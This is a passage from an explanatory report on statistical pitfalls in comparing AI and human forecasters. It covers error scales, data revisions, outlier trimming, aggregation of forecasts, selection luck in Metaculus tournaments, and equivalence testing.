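The ranking of agents also changes with the scale. In a later test, from 9 July to 7 August 2026, GPT-5 had a smaller relative error than a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent (0.349 against 0.482) but a worse share-price score (−0.118 against −0.080). Both measures used the same forecasts, so the rankings differ because of the measure, though one month of announcements is too little to show which agent is better.

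### Why a simple total depends on a few events

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much each series would contribute to a total of squared errors and compared this with its weight in their own score.

| Series | Share of raw total | Share of relative total | Share-price weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | <0.01% | 0.12% | 33.0% |
| ISM manufacturing index | <0.01% | <0.01% | 28.2% |
| Payrolls | 16.0% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
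| PCE price index | <0.01% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Producer prices | <0.01% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Unemployment rate | <0.01% | 0.02% | 0.57% |
| Existing home sales | 45.1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Payrolls and the four housing series account for more than 99.99% of the total raw error because they are counts in thousands. Relative errors remove that problem but can become very large when the figures being forecast are small. Producer prices changed by an average of 0.48% a month, so a miss of half a percentage point is larger than the typical figure, and squaring the error increases its influence. When Zhao and colleagues dropped each model's worst event, Qwen3-235B rose from fourth place to second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from third to fourth.

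Consumer prices account for a tiny share of the error partly because of how their change is reported. LiveMacroEval uses the annual change in consumer prices but the monthly change in producer prices. If consumer prices rose by 2.7% over a year and 0.3% over a month, switching to the monthly rate would multiply consumer prices' squared relative errors by about 80.

This is strong evidence against adding up squared relative errors, but it does not rule out equal weights. An evaluator could divide absolute errors by the usual surprise and weight the 16 series equally, which would reduce both the near-zero problem and the influence of the worst events. The share-price weights are concentrated too. Four series get 79% of the weight, and the score is about as diversified as one based on 4.7 equally weighted series.

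### Is market impact the right weight for policy?

Share-price weights have the advantage of coming from data rather than from the evaluator's preferences. Economists have also long combined surprises this way. For an investor who trades on announcements, these weights measure something close to what matters.

Unemployment gets about one fifty-eighth of the weight of consumer prices because of its small effect on share prices, but it can still be important to a government. Higher unemployment hurts profits but also makes interest-rate cuts more likely, so the two effects on share prices can partly cancel. The estimate is also uncertain, since its sign changes when the researchers leave out the pandemic months of 2020. The PCE price index, which the Federal Reserve targets, gets only 3%, probably because investors can work out most of it from consumer and producer prices published earlier.

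The score also adds up the predicted effects of figures released at the same moment. If an agent overestimates both payrolls and unemployment, the errors partly cancel because they push the predicted share price in opposite directions. But a labour ministry planning benefit payments would count both errors.

A policy user should instead weight errors by how much harm they do. If an error of 10 thousand jobs harms a ministry as much as an error of 0.1 points of inflation, the ministry should treat one point of inflation as equivalent to 100 thousand jobs, which makes the AI in the opening example the better forecaster. For a central bank that cares more about inflation, the panel may be better. The evaluator can serve both by publishing the errors for each series, and should fix the weights in any headline score before seeing the results.

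### Average error and share of wins

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports each variable separately, but its results still depend on the measure. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. In each round, the model answered as 2,368 invented experts, and the researchers compared the median of those answers with the median from about 56 real respondents. As in Hansen and colleagues' study of the US survey, the prompts included the previous round's human medians.

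For euro-area growth two years ahead, GPT-4o's average error in the rounds up to 2023 was 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the economists. But GPT-4o was closer to the outcome only 26% of the time, compared with 28% for the economists, and the rest were ties.

One forecaster can win more rounds while the other has the lower mean and median error, because a share of wins doesn't measure the size of the errors. Suppose the AI's errors in three rounds are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.3, and the economists' are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2. The economists win two of the three rounds, but the AI has the lower mean error (0.73 against 0.77) and the lower median error (0.6 against 0.9).

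The reported averages appear to be medians, although Iadisernia and Camassa define them as means. Euro-area GDP fell by more than 6% in 2020, while economists in the four 2019 survey rounds expected it to grow by more than 1%. Those four rounds alone would add over 0.6 points to a mean across 44 rounds, yet the reported error for growth one year ahead is 0.50. The pandemic would barely change a median, so the comparison of 0.60 with 0.90 describes typical rounds and shows little about who forecast the largest shock better.

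The shares of wins are also hard to interpret. At most six rounds took place after the model's training data ended, but the reported shares for current-year inflation in that period are 28% for the AI and 68% for the economists, which are impossible with so few rounds. The researchers also mark every result in that period as significant at the 1% level, although winning all six rounds would reach only 1.6% on the test they describe. They probably counted each invented expert's answer separately. Those answers were nearly identical, so thousands of them provide little more evidence than one.

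In those later rounds, the economists had a smaller error on current-year inflation (0.01 points against 0.10), and GPT-4o had a smaller error on current-year unemployment (0.05 against 0.15). All four errors are in percentage points, but adding the inflation and unemployment errors together would still assume that a tenth of a point matters equally for both.

### First release or revised figure?

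Official statistics can change after publication, so a forecast's error can depend on which version it is compared with. Asimakopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain that statistical agencies must balance speed against accuracy. The first estimate of euro-area GDP appears about 30 days after a quarter ends and is based on incomplete data. More accurate annual sources become available later.

Suppose the first estimate of growth is 1.4% and the agency later revises it to 2.2%. An AI forecast of 2.1% misses the first figure by 0.7 percentage points and the revised one by 0.1. A human forecast of 1.5% misses them by 0.1 and 0.7. Which forecast is more accurate therefore depends on the vintage, or version of the data, used to score them.

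Revisions do not always favour one side. Let R be the revision, a the AI's forecast and h the human's. With squared errors, the average difference in loss changes as follows:

D(revised) = D(first) + 2E[R(h − a)].

If revisions average zero and are unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, the last term is zero. Both sides' errors then grow, but neither side gains an advantage on average. Using the revised figure helps the AI if it tends to forecast higher than the humans when the later revision is upward. In the example, D goes from 0.48 to −0.48.

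Which release of the data is fair to score against depends on what each side was trying to forecast, which is often unclear. *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?* (Clements, 2017) found that around a fifth of individual forecasters put some weight on later estimates. The evidence in the published version (2019) is for consumer spending and the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices. *Predicting early data revisions to US GDP* (Clements and Galvão, 2017) shows that survey forecasts efficiently anticipate the first revised estimate of US growth. Scoring such forecasts only against the first release could make them look worse than they are.

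LiveMacroEval scores all forecasts against the first release, which suits its consensus baseline because economists submit their estimates for a particular announcement. Iadisernia and Camassa use the first annual average available after the year ends. They prompted GPT-4o for "real GDP growth" in a given year without specifying a vintage. In rounds before its training cutoff, GPT-4o may also have recalled a mix of first and revised figures, as the Claude model tested by Crane and colleagues did.

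A growth forecast starts from an earlier level, so it also matters which version of the data each forecaster uses. Clements (2012) found in *Do professional forecasters pay attention to data releases?* that professional forecasters as a group do not always update their view of the current economy when agencies revise the data. LiveMacroEval prompted its agents to use the latest revisions. An AI could therefore gain an advantage by starting from newer figures, even if it is no better at judging the coming month.

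Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes treating the first published value and the value a fixed number of days later, such as 180, as separate targets. Ahmed has tested the method only on artificial data, but an evaluator can define targets this way without using the model. AI and human forecasters would then know which figure to forecast. A user who sets this month's interest rate could look at the error against the first value, while one who plans a budget around what the economy actually did could look at the error against the later value.

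## What happens when extreme errors are trimmed?

Even when all errors are on the same scale, one very large error may decide which forecaster has the lower average error. Suppose an AI system and a human answer ten questions. The AI errs by 1 nine times and by 20 once, while the human errs by 2 each time. The AI's mean error is 2.9 and the human's is 2.0, so the human looks more accurate. If the evaluator drops each side's largest error, the AI's mean falls to 1.0 and the human's stays at 2.0, so the AI looks twice as accurate.

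Trimming means leaving out the most extreme values before averaging. Winsorizing keeps the same number of values but replaces each extreme one with the nearest remaining value. Here it would change the AI's error of 20 to 1. An evaluator can also cap errors at a fixed size.

| Summary of the ten errors | AI | Human | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9 | 2.0 | Human |
| Mean without each side's largest error | 1.0 | 2.0 | AI |
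| Mean after winsorizing each side's largest error | 1.0 | 2.0 | AI |
| Median | 1 | 2 | AI |
| Mean with errors capped at 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 | AI |
| Mean with errors capped at 12 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Human |
| Mean squared error | 40.9 | 4.0 | Human |

The trimmed mean would be the same if the AI had missed by 20,000 instead of 20. The ordinary mean has the opposite weakness. It depends heavily on the one large error, and ten questions are too few to show how often the AI makes such errors. If the AI errs by 20 on a share q of questions and by 1 on the rest, its long-run average error is 1 + 19q, which is lower than the human's whenever q is below about 5%. One large error in ten is consistent with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Trimming in effect sets q to zero, but the evaluator needs more questions to estimate it.

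### Trimming forecasts before the outcome

Trimming a panel's forecasts before anyone knows the outcome is much less controversial. Suppose five economists forecast inflation of 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.5% and 9.0%. Their mean is 3.6%, well above what four of them expect. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, the mean is 2.33%. The winsorized mean is 2.34%, and the median is 2.3%.

In general, let f₍₁₎ to f₍N₎ be the N forecasts in increasing order, and let K be the number to trim at each end. The two averages are

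trimmed mean = (f₍K+1₎ + … + f₍N−K₎) / (N − 2K)

winsorized mean = (K f₍K+1₎ + f₍K+1₎ + … + f₍N−K₎ + K f₍N−K₎) / N.

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that trimmed and Winsorized means were both slightly more accurate than the simple mean in their data. AI developers use similar methods to combine repeated answers from a model. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) asks a model five times whether a merger will go through and takes the median. For probabilities, the method may matter little. When Alur and colleagues combined ten AI forecasts per question, the Brier score was 0.1140 with the simple mean, 0.1142 with the highest and lowest forecasts dropped, and 0.1138 with the median.

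These methods are fair because the evaluator still scores the combined forecast in full. If inflation turns out to be 8%, the economists' trimmed mean misses by 5.7 points and their simple mean by only 4.4, because trimming removed the one forecast that was nearly right.

### Dropping errors after the outcome

Trimming extreme errors afterwards removes failures from the record. Suppose the ten questions were a health ministry's monthly forecasts of demand for a medicine, in thousands of doses. Spare stock might cover a shortfall of one or two thousand, but a shortfall of 20 thousand would leave patients untreated. If errors were trimmed, the report would recommend the AI but omit the month for which the ministry most needed a backup plan.

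Trimming can also give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Suppose that 100 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and five of them happen. A forecaster who always answers 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always answers 0% has a worse score of 0.05. If the evaluator drops each forecaster's five worst results, the scores become 0.0025 and 0. The forecaster who always answers 0% now has the better score, so the trimmed score is no longer a proper scoring rule.

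*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the more general problem with selecting cases by their outcomes. In its simulations, one forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the second's is 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the first's is 1.35 and the second's is 1.16, so the forecaster who always exaggerates looks better, as would someone who constantly predicts disaster. Dropping extreme outcomes has the opposite effect and favours people who never predict disaster.

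Using the same cutoff for both sides can still distort the comparison. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, showed that removing outliers separately from each group in an experiment too often finds a difference where none exists. A common cutoff avoids this when the groups are alike. But Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, simulated groups that truly differed and found that a common cutoff usually distorted the difference, sometimes enough to reverse it. In the ten-question example, a common cutoff of 10 would remove only the AI's error of 20.

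In forecasting comparisons, both sides answer the same questions, but their largest errors may be on different ones. Dropping each side's largest error would then leave the two sides with different question sets, so an evaluator who excludes a question should exclude it for both.

### One unusual question in a study of AI assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI assistants help people forecast. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including a share index, the number of commercial flights and the rouble's exchange rate. Each participant could consult one of three randomly assigned assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers told one to follow the principles of superforecasting and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group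 had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

People with the superforecasting GPT-4-Turbo assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assisted groups could easily be due to chance. It is surprising that the biased assistant seemed to help as much, since the superforecasting assistant gave better forecasts on all six questions when the researchers queried both directly.

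The third question, about bitcoin's hash rate, explains most of this result. The hash rate measures the computing power behind the cryptocurrency and is a very large number. Many people answered far too low, and some may have given bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The median answer from people with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and therefore closer to the truth. With this question excluded, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the difference between them became statistically significant.

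| Group | Mean error, six questions | Mean error, without hash rate | Median-based error, six questions | Median-based error, without hash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The last two columns come from a separate calculation that used each group's median on each question. A median limits the influence of a few unusual people, but it doesn't help when most people get the same question badly wrong. The hash rate question still accounted for about three-quarters of the control group's total on this measure, and excluding it moved the biased assistant from first place to last.

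Even the results for all six questions involved trimming. Schoenegger and colleagues first removed the largest and smallest 5% of errors, which they call winsorizing, although removing values is trimming. They then divided the errors on each question by the control group's standard deviation and winsorized them at three standard deviations. Their preregistered plan applied the 5% rule only to the control group. They disclose that they extended it to everyone after finding in the data that average errors on some questions differed between groups by up to a factor of a thousand.

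Excluding the hash rate question is reasonable if people confused it with a price, because their answers then measured a misunderstanding more than forecasting skill. But a good assistant should clear up such misunderstandings. The superforecasting assistant's own forecast was 49% too low, and many of the people using it were much further off. Excluding the question therefore hides a case in which people had access to a better figure and did not benefit from it. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned the exclusion and acknowledge that the ranking of the two assistants needs replication. The finding that both assistants beat the control is firmer, because it holds by mean error with or without the question.

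The experiment measures assistance and does not show whether AI forecasts better than people. Every participant had some kind of AI assistant, so there was no unaided group. The models in the experiment are also old. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament about business ventures in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best human's forecasts lowered the correlation to 0.67. But the researchers combined finished forecasts, so they did not test whether people improve by talking to a model.

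### Forecasts of treatment effects, with every error included

Vivalt (2026) kept extreme errors in the analysis in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict how much each programme would change outcomes such as school results or job applications. The models had no search tools, and the experiments' results came out after the models' training cutoffs. Vivalt divided each error by the outcome's standard deviation. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.1 is 1.5 points.

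Vivalt did not winsorize the results or the forecasts. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, its mean absolute error was 0.098 and its mean squared error was 0.021. The gap between the median and the mean indicates that most forecasts were close and a few were far off. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same median absolute error, the mean absolute error would have been about 0.063 and the mean squared error about 0.006.

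A few papers account for much of the squared error, but the result doesn't depend on any single one. Leaving out one paper at a time gives values between 0.018 and 0.022. The weighting matters more. Vivalt weights every paper equally, and weighting every question equally instead lowers the result to 0.016.

As a benchmark, Vivalt forecast each paper's effects using the average effect in the other papers. Compared with this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's median error was about a third smaller, its mean error about a fifth smaller and its mean squared error about two-fifths smaller. The AI did better on all three measures, so its advantage over the benchmark does not depend on how much weight extreme errors get. But the study's benchmarks are statistical, and it has no human panel. Its remark that AI has outperformed humans on other forecasting tasks relies on other research.

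Vivalt's figures also show that removing unusual cases can hide a forecaster's successes. GPT-5.5 forecast 36 papers, 32 of which appeared in February or later. Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.086 on all 36 papers but 0.054 on the 32, so the four January papers must have reported very large effects. GPT-5.5's error was 0.032 on all 36 and 0.033 on the 32, which means it largely anticipated those effects. Its error was 62% lower than the no-effect forecast's on the full set but only 39% lower without the January papers. An evaluator who discarded those four papers as outliers would have lost much of the evidence of the model's skill. Leakage probably doesn't explain this result, because GPT-5.1, with a cutoff more than a year earlier, also did well on the January papers.

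Some large errors come from the experiments themselves. By chance, a small trial can report an effect far from the true one, making even a perfect forecast of the true effect look wrong. Vivalt adjusts for this by subtracting each result's squared standard error, which is the expected sampling noise, from the squared forecast error. Where standard errors were available, this lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015. The adjustment treats large and small errors alike, so it is better than deleting the results that look least plausible.

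### When exclusion is defensible

An evaluator should correct recording errors when there is evidence of them. If a forecaster's notes give 2.5% and the spreadsheet has 25%, the spreadsheet is wrong. *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?* (2026), which examines 358 meta-analyses in the behavioural sciences, recommends correcting documented mistakes and keeping the corrected values. It also recommends omitting unexplained outliers and reporting the results with and without them. Karch would keep these outliers and use statistical methods that are less sensitive to extremes. Keeping them is the better default for forecasts, because an unexplained large error may be one that a user would face in practice.

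Unit mistakes need more care. Vivalt's checkers converted some forecasts, for instance when a model had answered in the wrong units. They saw the question, the forecast and the model's explanation, but not the result or the size of the error, so they could not favour conversions that improved the score. Human forecasts should get the same check. But if an AI system would send its answers straight to a user, a wrong unit is a real failure, and the evaluator should also report the uncorrected score.

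A rule fixed in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing exclusions that produce a preferred winner. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends writing down the criteria before running a test and never excluding a result because it was unfavourable. It also counts crashes as results. But a rule that drops the worst 5% of errors would reward forecasters who ignore rare events, even if it were fixed in advance. The rule should depend on something other than accuracy, such as whether the organisers cancelled a question because its wording was ambiguous.

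Evaluators can reduce the weight of extreme errors by choosing a suitable score before the test. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) studies a loss that squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. For an error e and a threshold k, the loss is usually e²/2 when |e| is at most k and k|e| − k²/2 when it is larger. With k = 2, the average loss in the ten-question example is 4.25 for the AI and 2.0 for the human. Half the squared error would have given 20.45 and 2.0, so the large error counts for much less, but the human still has the lower average loss. A fixed cap on the loss is reasonable if the user's own losses stop growing at that point, as they might under an insurance contract.

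Evaluators should report any trimmed result beside the full one. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a study of whether disagreement among AI models predicts larger errors in forecasts of asset prices, removes the largest 1% of errors only as a check on its main analysis. The result was inconclusive with and without those errors. For the ten questions, the evaluator would report mean errors of 2.9 for the AI forecasts and 2.0 for the human ones, then 1.0 and 2.0 without each side's largest error, and add that one question produced 69% of the AI's total error. The evaluator should also identify that question and explain what went wrong.

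It should also state whether the forecaster warned that the error could be large. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and wider ranges generally accompanied larger errors. A ministry that sees a wide range can order extra stock or ask for a second opinion. A large error within that range may therefore do less harm than a smaller error that the forecaster had presented as almost impossible.

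## Which forecasters represent each side, and when is a small gap a tie?

Wilson reports that in summer 2026, Metaculus' ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 head-to-head points per question and a team of all 274 bots by 12.08. The second gap is like giving the actual outcome 80% instead of 71%. The Pros were the same people in both comparisons, so whether AI was about level with them or far behind depended on which bots represented it.

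### Why a median usually beats its members

Imagine that five people give an event chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.11, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.51 and 0.49. The mean wins by 0.02 either way, because for any N forecasts with mean f̄,

(f̄ − o)² = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − o)² − (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)².

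The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it is never negative. The mean forecast's score is therefore at least as good as the forecasters' average score, and better whenever they disagree. The median has no such guarantee but usually does about as well as the mean. The best forecaster, who gave 90% in this example, usually does at least as well as either, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

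Combining forecasts helps less when people make the same mistakes. If each forecast has a random error with standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the mean is

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If the random error in one person's forecasts has a standard deviation s of 12 percentage points, it adds 0.0144 to their expected Brier score. Averaging the forecasts of eight such people reduces this to 0.0018 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.0081 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

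A reader raised this problem in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 ForecastBench results. GPT-4.5, the best model, had scored 0.101 and the superforecaster median 0.081. The reader objected that this compared a single model with a crowd, and proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. On the rough figures above, combining eight people would explain 0.006 to 0.013 of the 0.020 gap, so much of the superforecasters' lead may have come from the panel's size.

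The objection matters less to a buyer, since a company that hires superforecasters normally receives their combined forecast. It also applies less to systems such as Cassi AI's, which already combine forecasts from several models. But combining forecasts may improve AI accuracy less than human accuracy, because runs of the same model are likely to share many errors.

### Individuals and teams in FutureEval

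In Metaculus' spring 2026 results, the gap between bots and the Pro team depended on how many bots were combined. The best bot alone trailed the Pros by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus added bots in order of ranking, so each larger team included weaker forecasters, whose errors eventually outweighed the benefit of combining.

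Crowds of human forecasters also do well. Metaculus' Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, ahead of almost all the individuals who contributed to it.

When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The Pros averaged a Peer score of 22.6, and the ten highest-placed bots averaged 17.3. This gap of about 5 points is roughly four times the gap between the two teams. One likely reason is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast could already draw on the group's, while the bots had more to gain from combining theirs.

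The individual ranking also depended on participation, because Metaculus ranked by total points. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the Pros had, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. The 95% confidence interval for its average ran from 11 to 35, so its score may just have been luck. By summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

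A model running on a fixed prompt is a weaker representative of AI than a developer's full system. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the best such model about 16 Peer points behind the Pros in May 2026. It also reports that the five best bots in autumn 2025 beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question because of better research and better ways of combining forecasts. The spring team's near tie with the Pros is therefore weak evidence of how well a ministry would do by typing a question into a chatbot.

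### FutureEval season by season

For the spring comparison, Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from each week's bot questions, with some limits to spread out the work. It dropped one ambiguous question, which left 63 binary, 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions. It combined the forecasts of each team's members by taking the median on binary questions, taking medians on multiple-choice questions and rescaling them to add up to 100%, and averaging the probability distributions on numeric questions.

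The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a Pro comparison. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
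| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

Metaculus published a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring. The table lists double that value because the other p-values are two-sided. The summer interval is an estimate based on the summer p-value.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026, because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so readers cannot tell from it when the bots caught up. The smaller changes are much less informative. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout the first four seasons, and Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change between spring and summer 2026.

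A close average can also hide a consistent difference. In Spring, neither side was clearly ahead on average score, but the Pros were closer to the outcome on 64% of the questions. If the two sides had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Many of the bots' wins, however, were by larger margins. The average matters more to a user who mainly fears large mistakes.

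The bots scored −2.51 on binary questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns against relying on these figures because the samples are small. Numeric questions can also give bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can use software to put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person has to draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

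### Picking the winners after the fact

The best score in a large field is partly due to luck. In spring, a typical leading bot's average score on the 99 shared questions had a standard error of about 4 points. If all 173 bots had been equally skilled and their luck independent, the highest average would still have been about 11 points above their true level. The bots did differ in skill, so luck explains less of the winner's score than this, but an evaluator who picks the top bot and compares it with the Pros on the same questions would still overstate its skill.

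This is why Metaculus picks its bot team on separate questions, taking the ten bots with the highest total scores. A bot can get onto the team by luck, but that luck does not carry over to the shared questions. Only six of the ten chosen bots also placed in the top ten on the shared questions. If Metaculus had used those questions to pick the team, it would have replaced the other four with bots that happened to do well in the comparison itself.

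The separation works fully only if the two sets of questions are unrelated. If a bot-only question is whether a central bank will raise rates and a shared question is what the rate will be, one lucky guess can raise a bot's score on both. Metaculus gives some related bot-only questions less weight, and in spring the same ten bots made the team with or without these weights.

Evaluators can also pick a favourable method after seeing the results. In spring, the four-bot team scored better than teams of any other size, but Metaculus reported the ten-bot team as its main result. Wilson and Bash say that when Metaculus simplified its selection method in early 2025, it chose the new method before knowing the results.

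Metaculus recruited the Pros on their past records, but it picked the bots at the end of the season, based on that season's results. A ministry could not have known in January which ten bots to combine. The evaluator could estimate how well a team would perform for such a user by choosing it from one season's results and scoring it in the next.

### People and bots in the Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and developers can enter their bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people finished first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen finished third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville,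 2026). By November, Alexander was citing the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans.

These placings are good evidence that AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters, but they cannot establish which group is better. They compare the most successful entries from a large field, and the same scores are used both to pick those entries and to judge their skill. People mostly compete as individuals, while an AI entry may combine many forecasts. Only people can win prize money, so the two sides may have different reasons to enter. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes such results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

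Fifty questions also leave a lot to chance. If luck affects Cup scores about as much as it affected the leading bots in FutureEval, it would typically move a forecaster's total by about 250 points, and Laertes led by only 40. In spring, Laertes had earned a place on the FutureEval team but finished outside the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together on the shared questions. The human rankings were unstable too. Alexander noted that only two of the people in the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten of the interim summer standings, though some of the others may not have entered.

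A new tournament tests earlier winners more fairly. An evaluator could take the leading people and bots from the final summer standings and compare only those forecasters on questions from the autumn Cup, which runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Luck in the summer would then no longer favour either side.

### Why p = 0.935 does not prove equality

The p-value for summer 2026 means that if the two teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally skilled.

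The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a Pro lead of 6.6 points to a bot lead of 6.0. If the Pros were truly 5 points better, which is like giving the actual outcome 80% instead of 76%, a season this noisy would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

The summer result is still some evidence that the teams are close. A gap as small as 0.26 points is about three times as likely if the teams are equal as if the Pros are 5 points better. Metaculus made the same distinction in spring, writing that its result "should not be confused with a tie". The ForecastBench p-values of 0.14 to 0.41 that Dominus cites also do not prove parity.

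### Setting a margin for parity

No finite sample can show that two forecasters are exactly equal. An evaluator can instead test whether the gap is too small to matter. The equivalence margin, δ, is the largest gap that would make no practical difference to the user. The evaluator sets it before seeing the results and declares parity only if

−δ < D < δ

holds for every value in the 90% confidence interval for D. The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests, one for each side being better by at least the margin, and each has a 5% risk of error.

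With a margin of 5 head-to-head points, the two 2026 seasons give a surprising result.

| Season | Gap | Approximate 90% confidence interval | Parity within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.3 to 1.8 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −5.5 to 5.0 | No |

Spring has the larger gap but provides stronger evidence of parity because its estimate is more precise. Weighting the two seasons by precision gives a combined gap of about −1.0, with an interval from −3.6 to 1.6. That supports parity within a margin of 5 points but not 3, so an evaluator who chose the margin after seeing these intervals could get either answer.

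The right margin depends on the decision. On the Brier scale, a margin of 0.01 allows one side's probabilities to be typically 10 percentage points away from the best possible forecast while the other side matches it, since 0.10² = 0.01. That might be acceptable for a general briefing but not for pricing insurance. A ministry that wants to replace a human panel with a cheaper AI system can use a one-sided test, because it only needs to know that the AI is not worse by more than the margin.

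A statistically significant gap can still fall within the margin. With 100,000 questions, an evaluator could show that one side is better by 0.002, but a user with a margin of 0.01 could treat the two as equivalent.

### How many questions are enough?

The sample-size formula used earlier for live tests, (2.8σ/D)², also applies here. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the standard deviation σ is 0.15, instead of the 0.2 assumed there, and the true Brier gap D is 0.01, the evaluator needs

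(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² = 1,764 questions.

| True Brier gap | Independent questions needed | Seasons with 99 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 1 |
| 0.026 (superforecasters' 2024 lead) | 261 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 18 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 72 |

At three seasons a year, 18 seasons would take six years, and developers would have replaced their bots many times by then. Proving parity is slightly harder, requiring about 1,930 questions for an 80% chance of success if the margin is 0.01 and the two sides really are equal. With only 99 questions, the 90% interval extends about 0.025 on either side of the observed gap, so even an observed gap of zero would support parity only with a margin almost as large as the superforecasters' lead in 2024.

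Fewer questions are needed when the two sides give similar forecasts, because the standard deviation of the head-to-head score (σ) is then smaller. The FutureEval intervals imply that σ fell from about 42 points per question in mid-2025 to 18 in spring 2026. The spring interval was therefore less than half as wide, although the number of questions rose only from 93 to 99.

Related questions raise the required number because they provide less independent evidence. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences in score within a group have correlation r, the evaluator needs

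1 + (m − 1)r

times as many. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 1,764 questions become about 3,200. If the correlation were 0.5 within each of the roughly 110 questions behind the superforecasters' 521 dataset forecasts, those forecasts would provide only as much evidence as about 180 independent ones.

Evaluators can limit the overlap between questions by allowing only a few about any one event. They should also calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups of related questions, because resampling individual questions would make the interval too narrow. Recruiting more forecasters may improve the forecast for each event, but it doesn't replace asking more questions, because each question still has only one outcome.

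## What should a claim state before policy relies on it?

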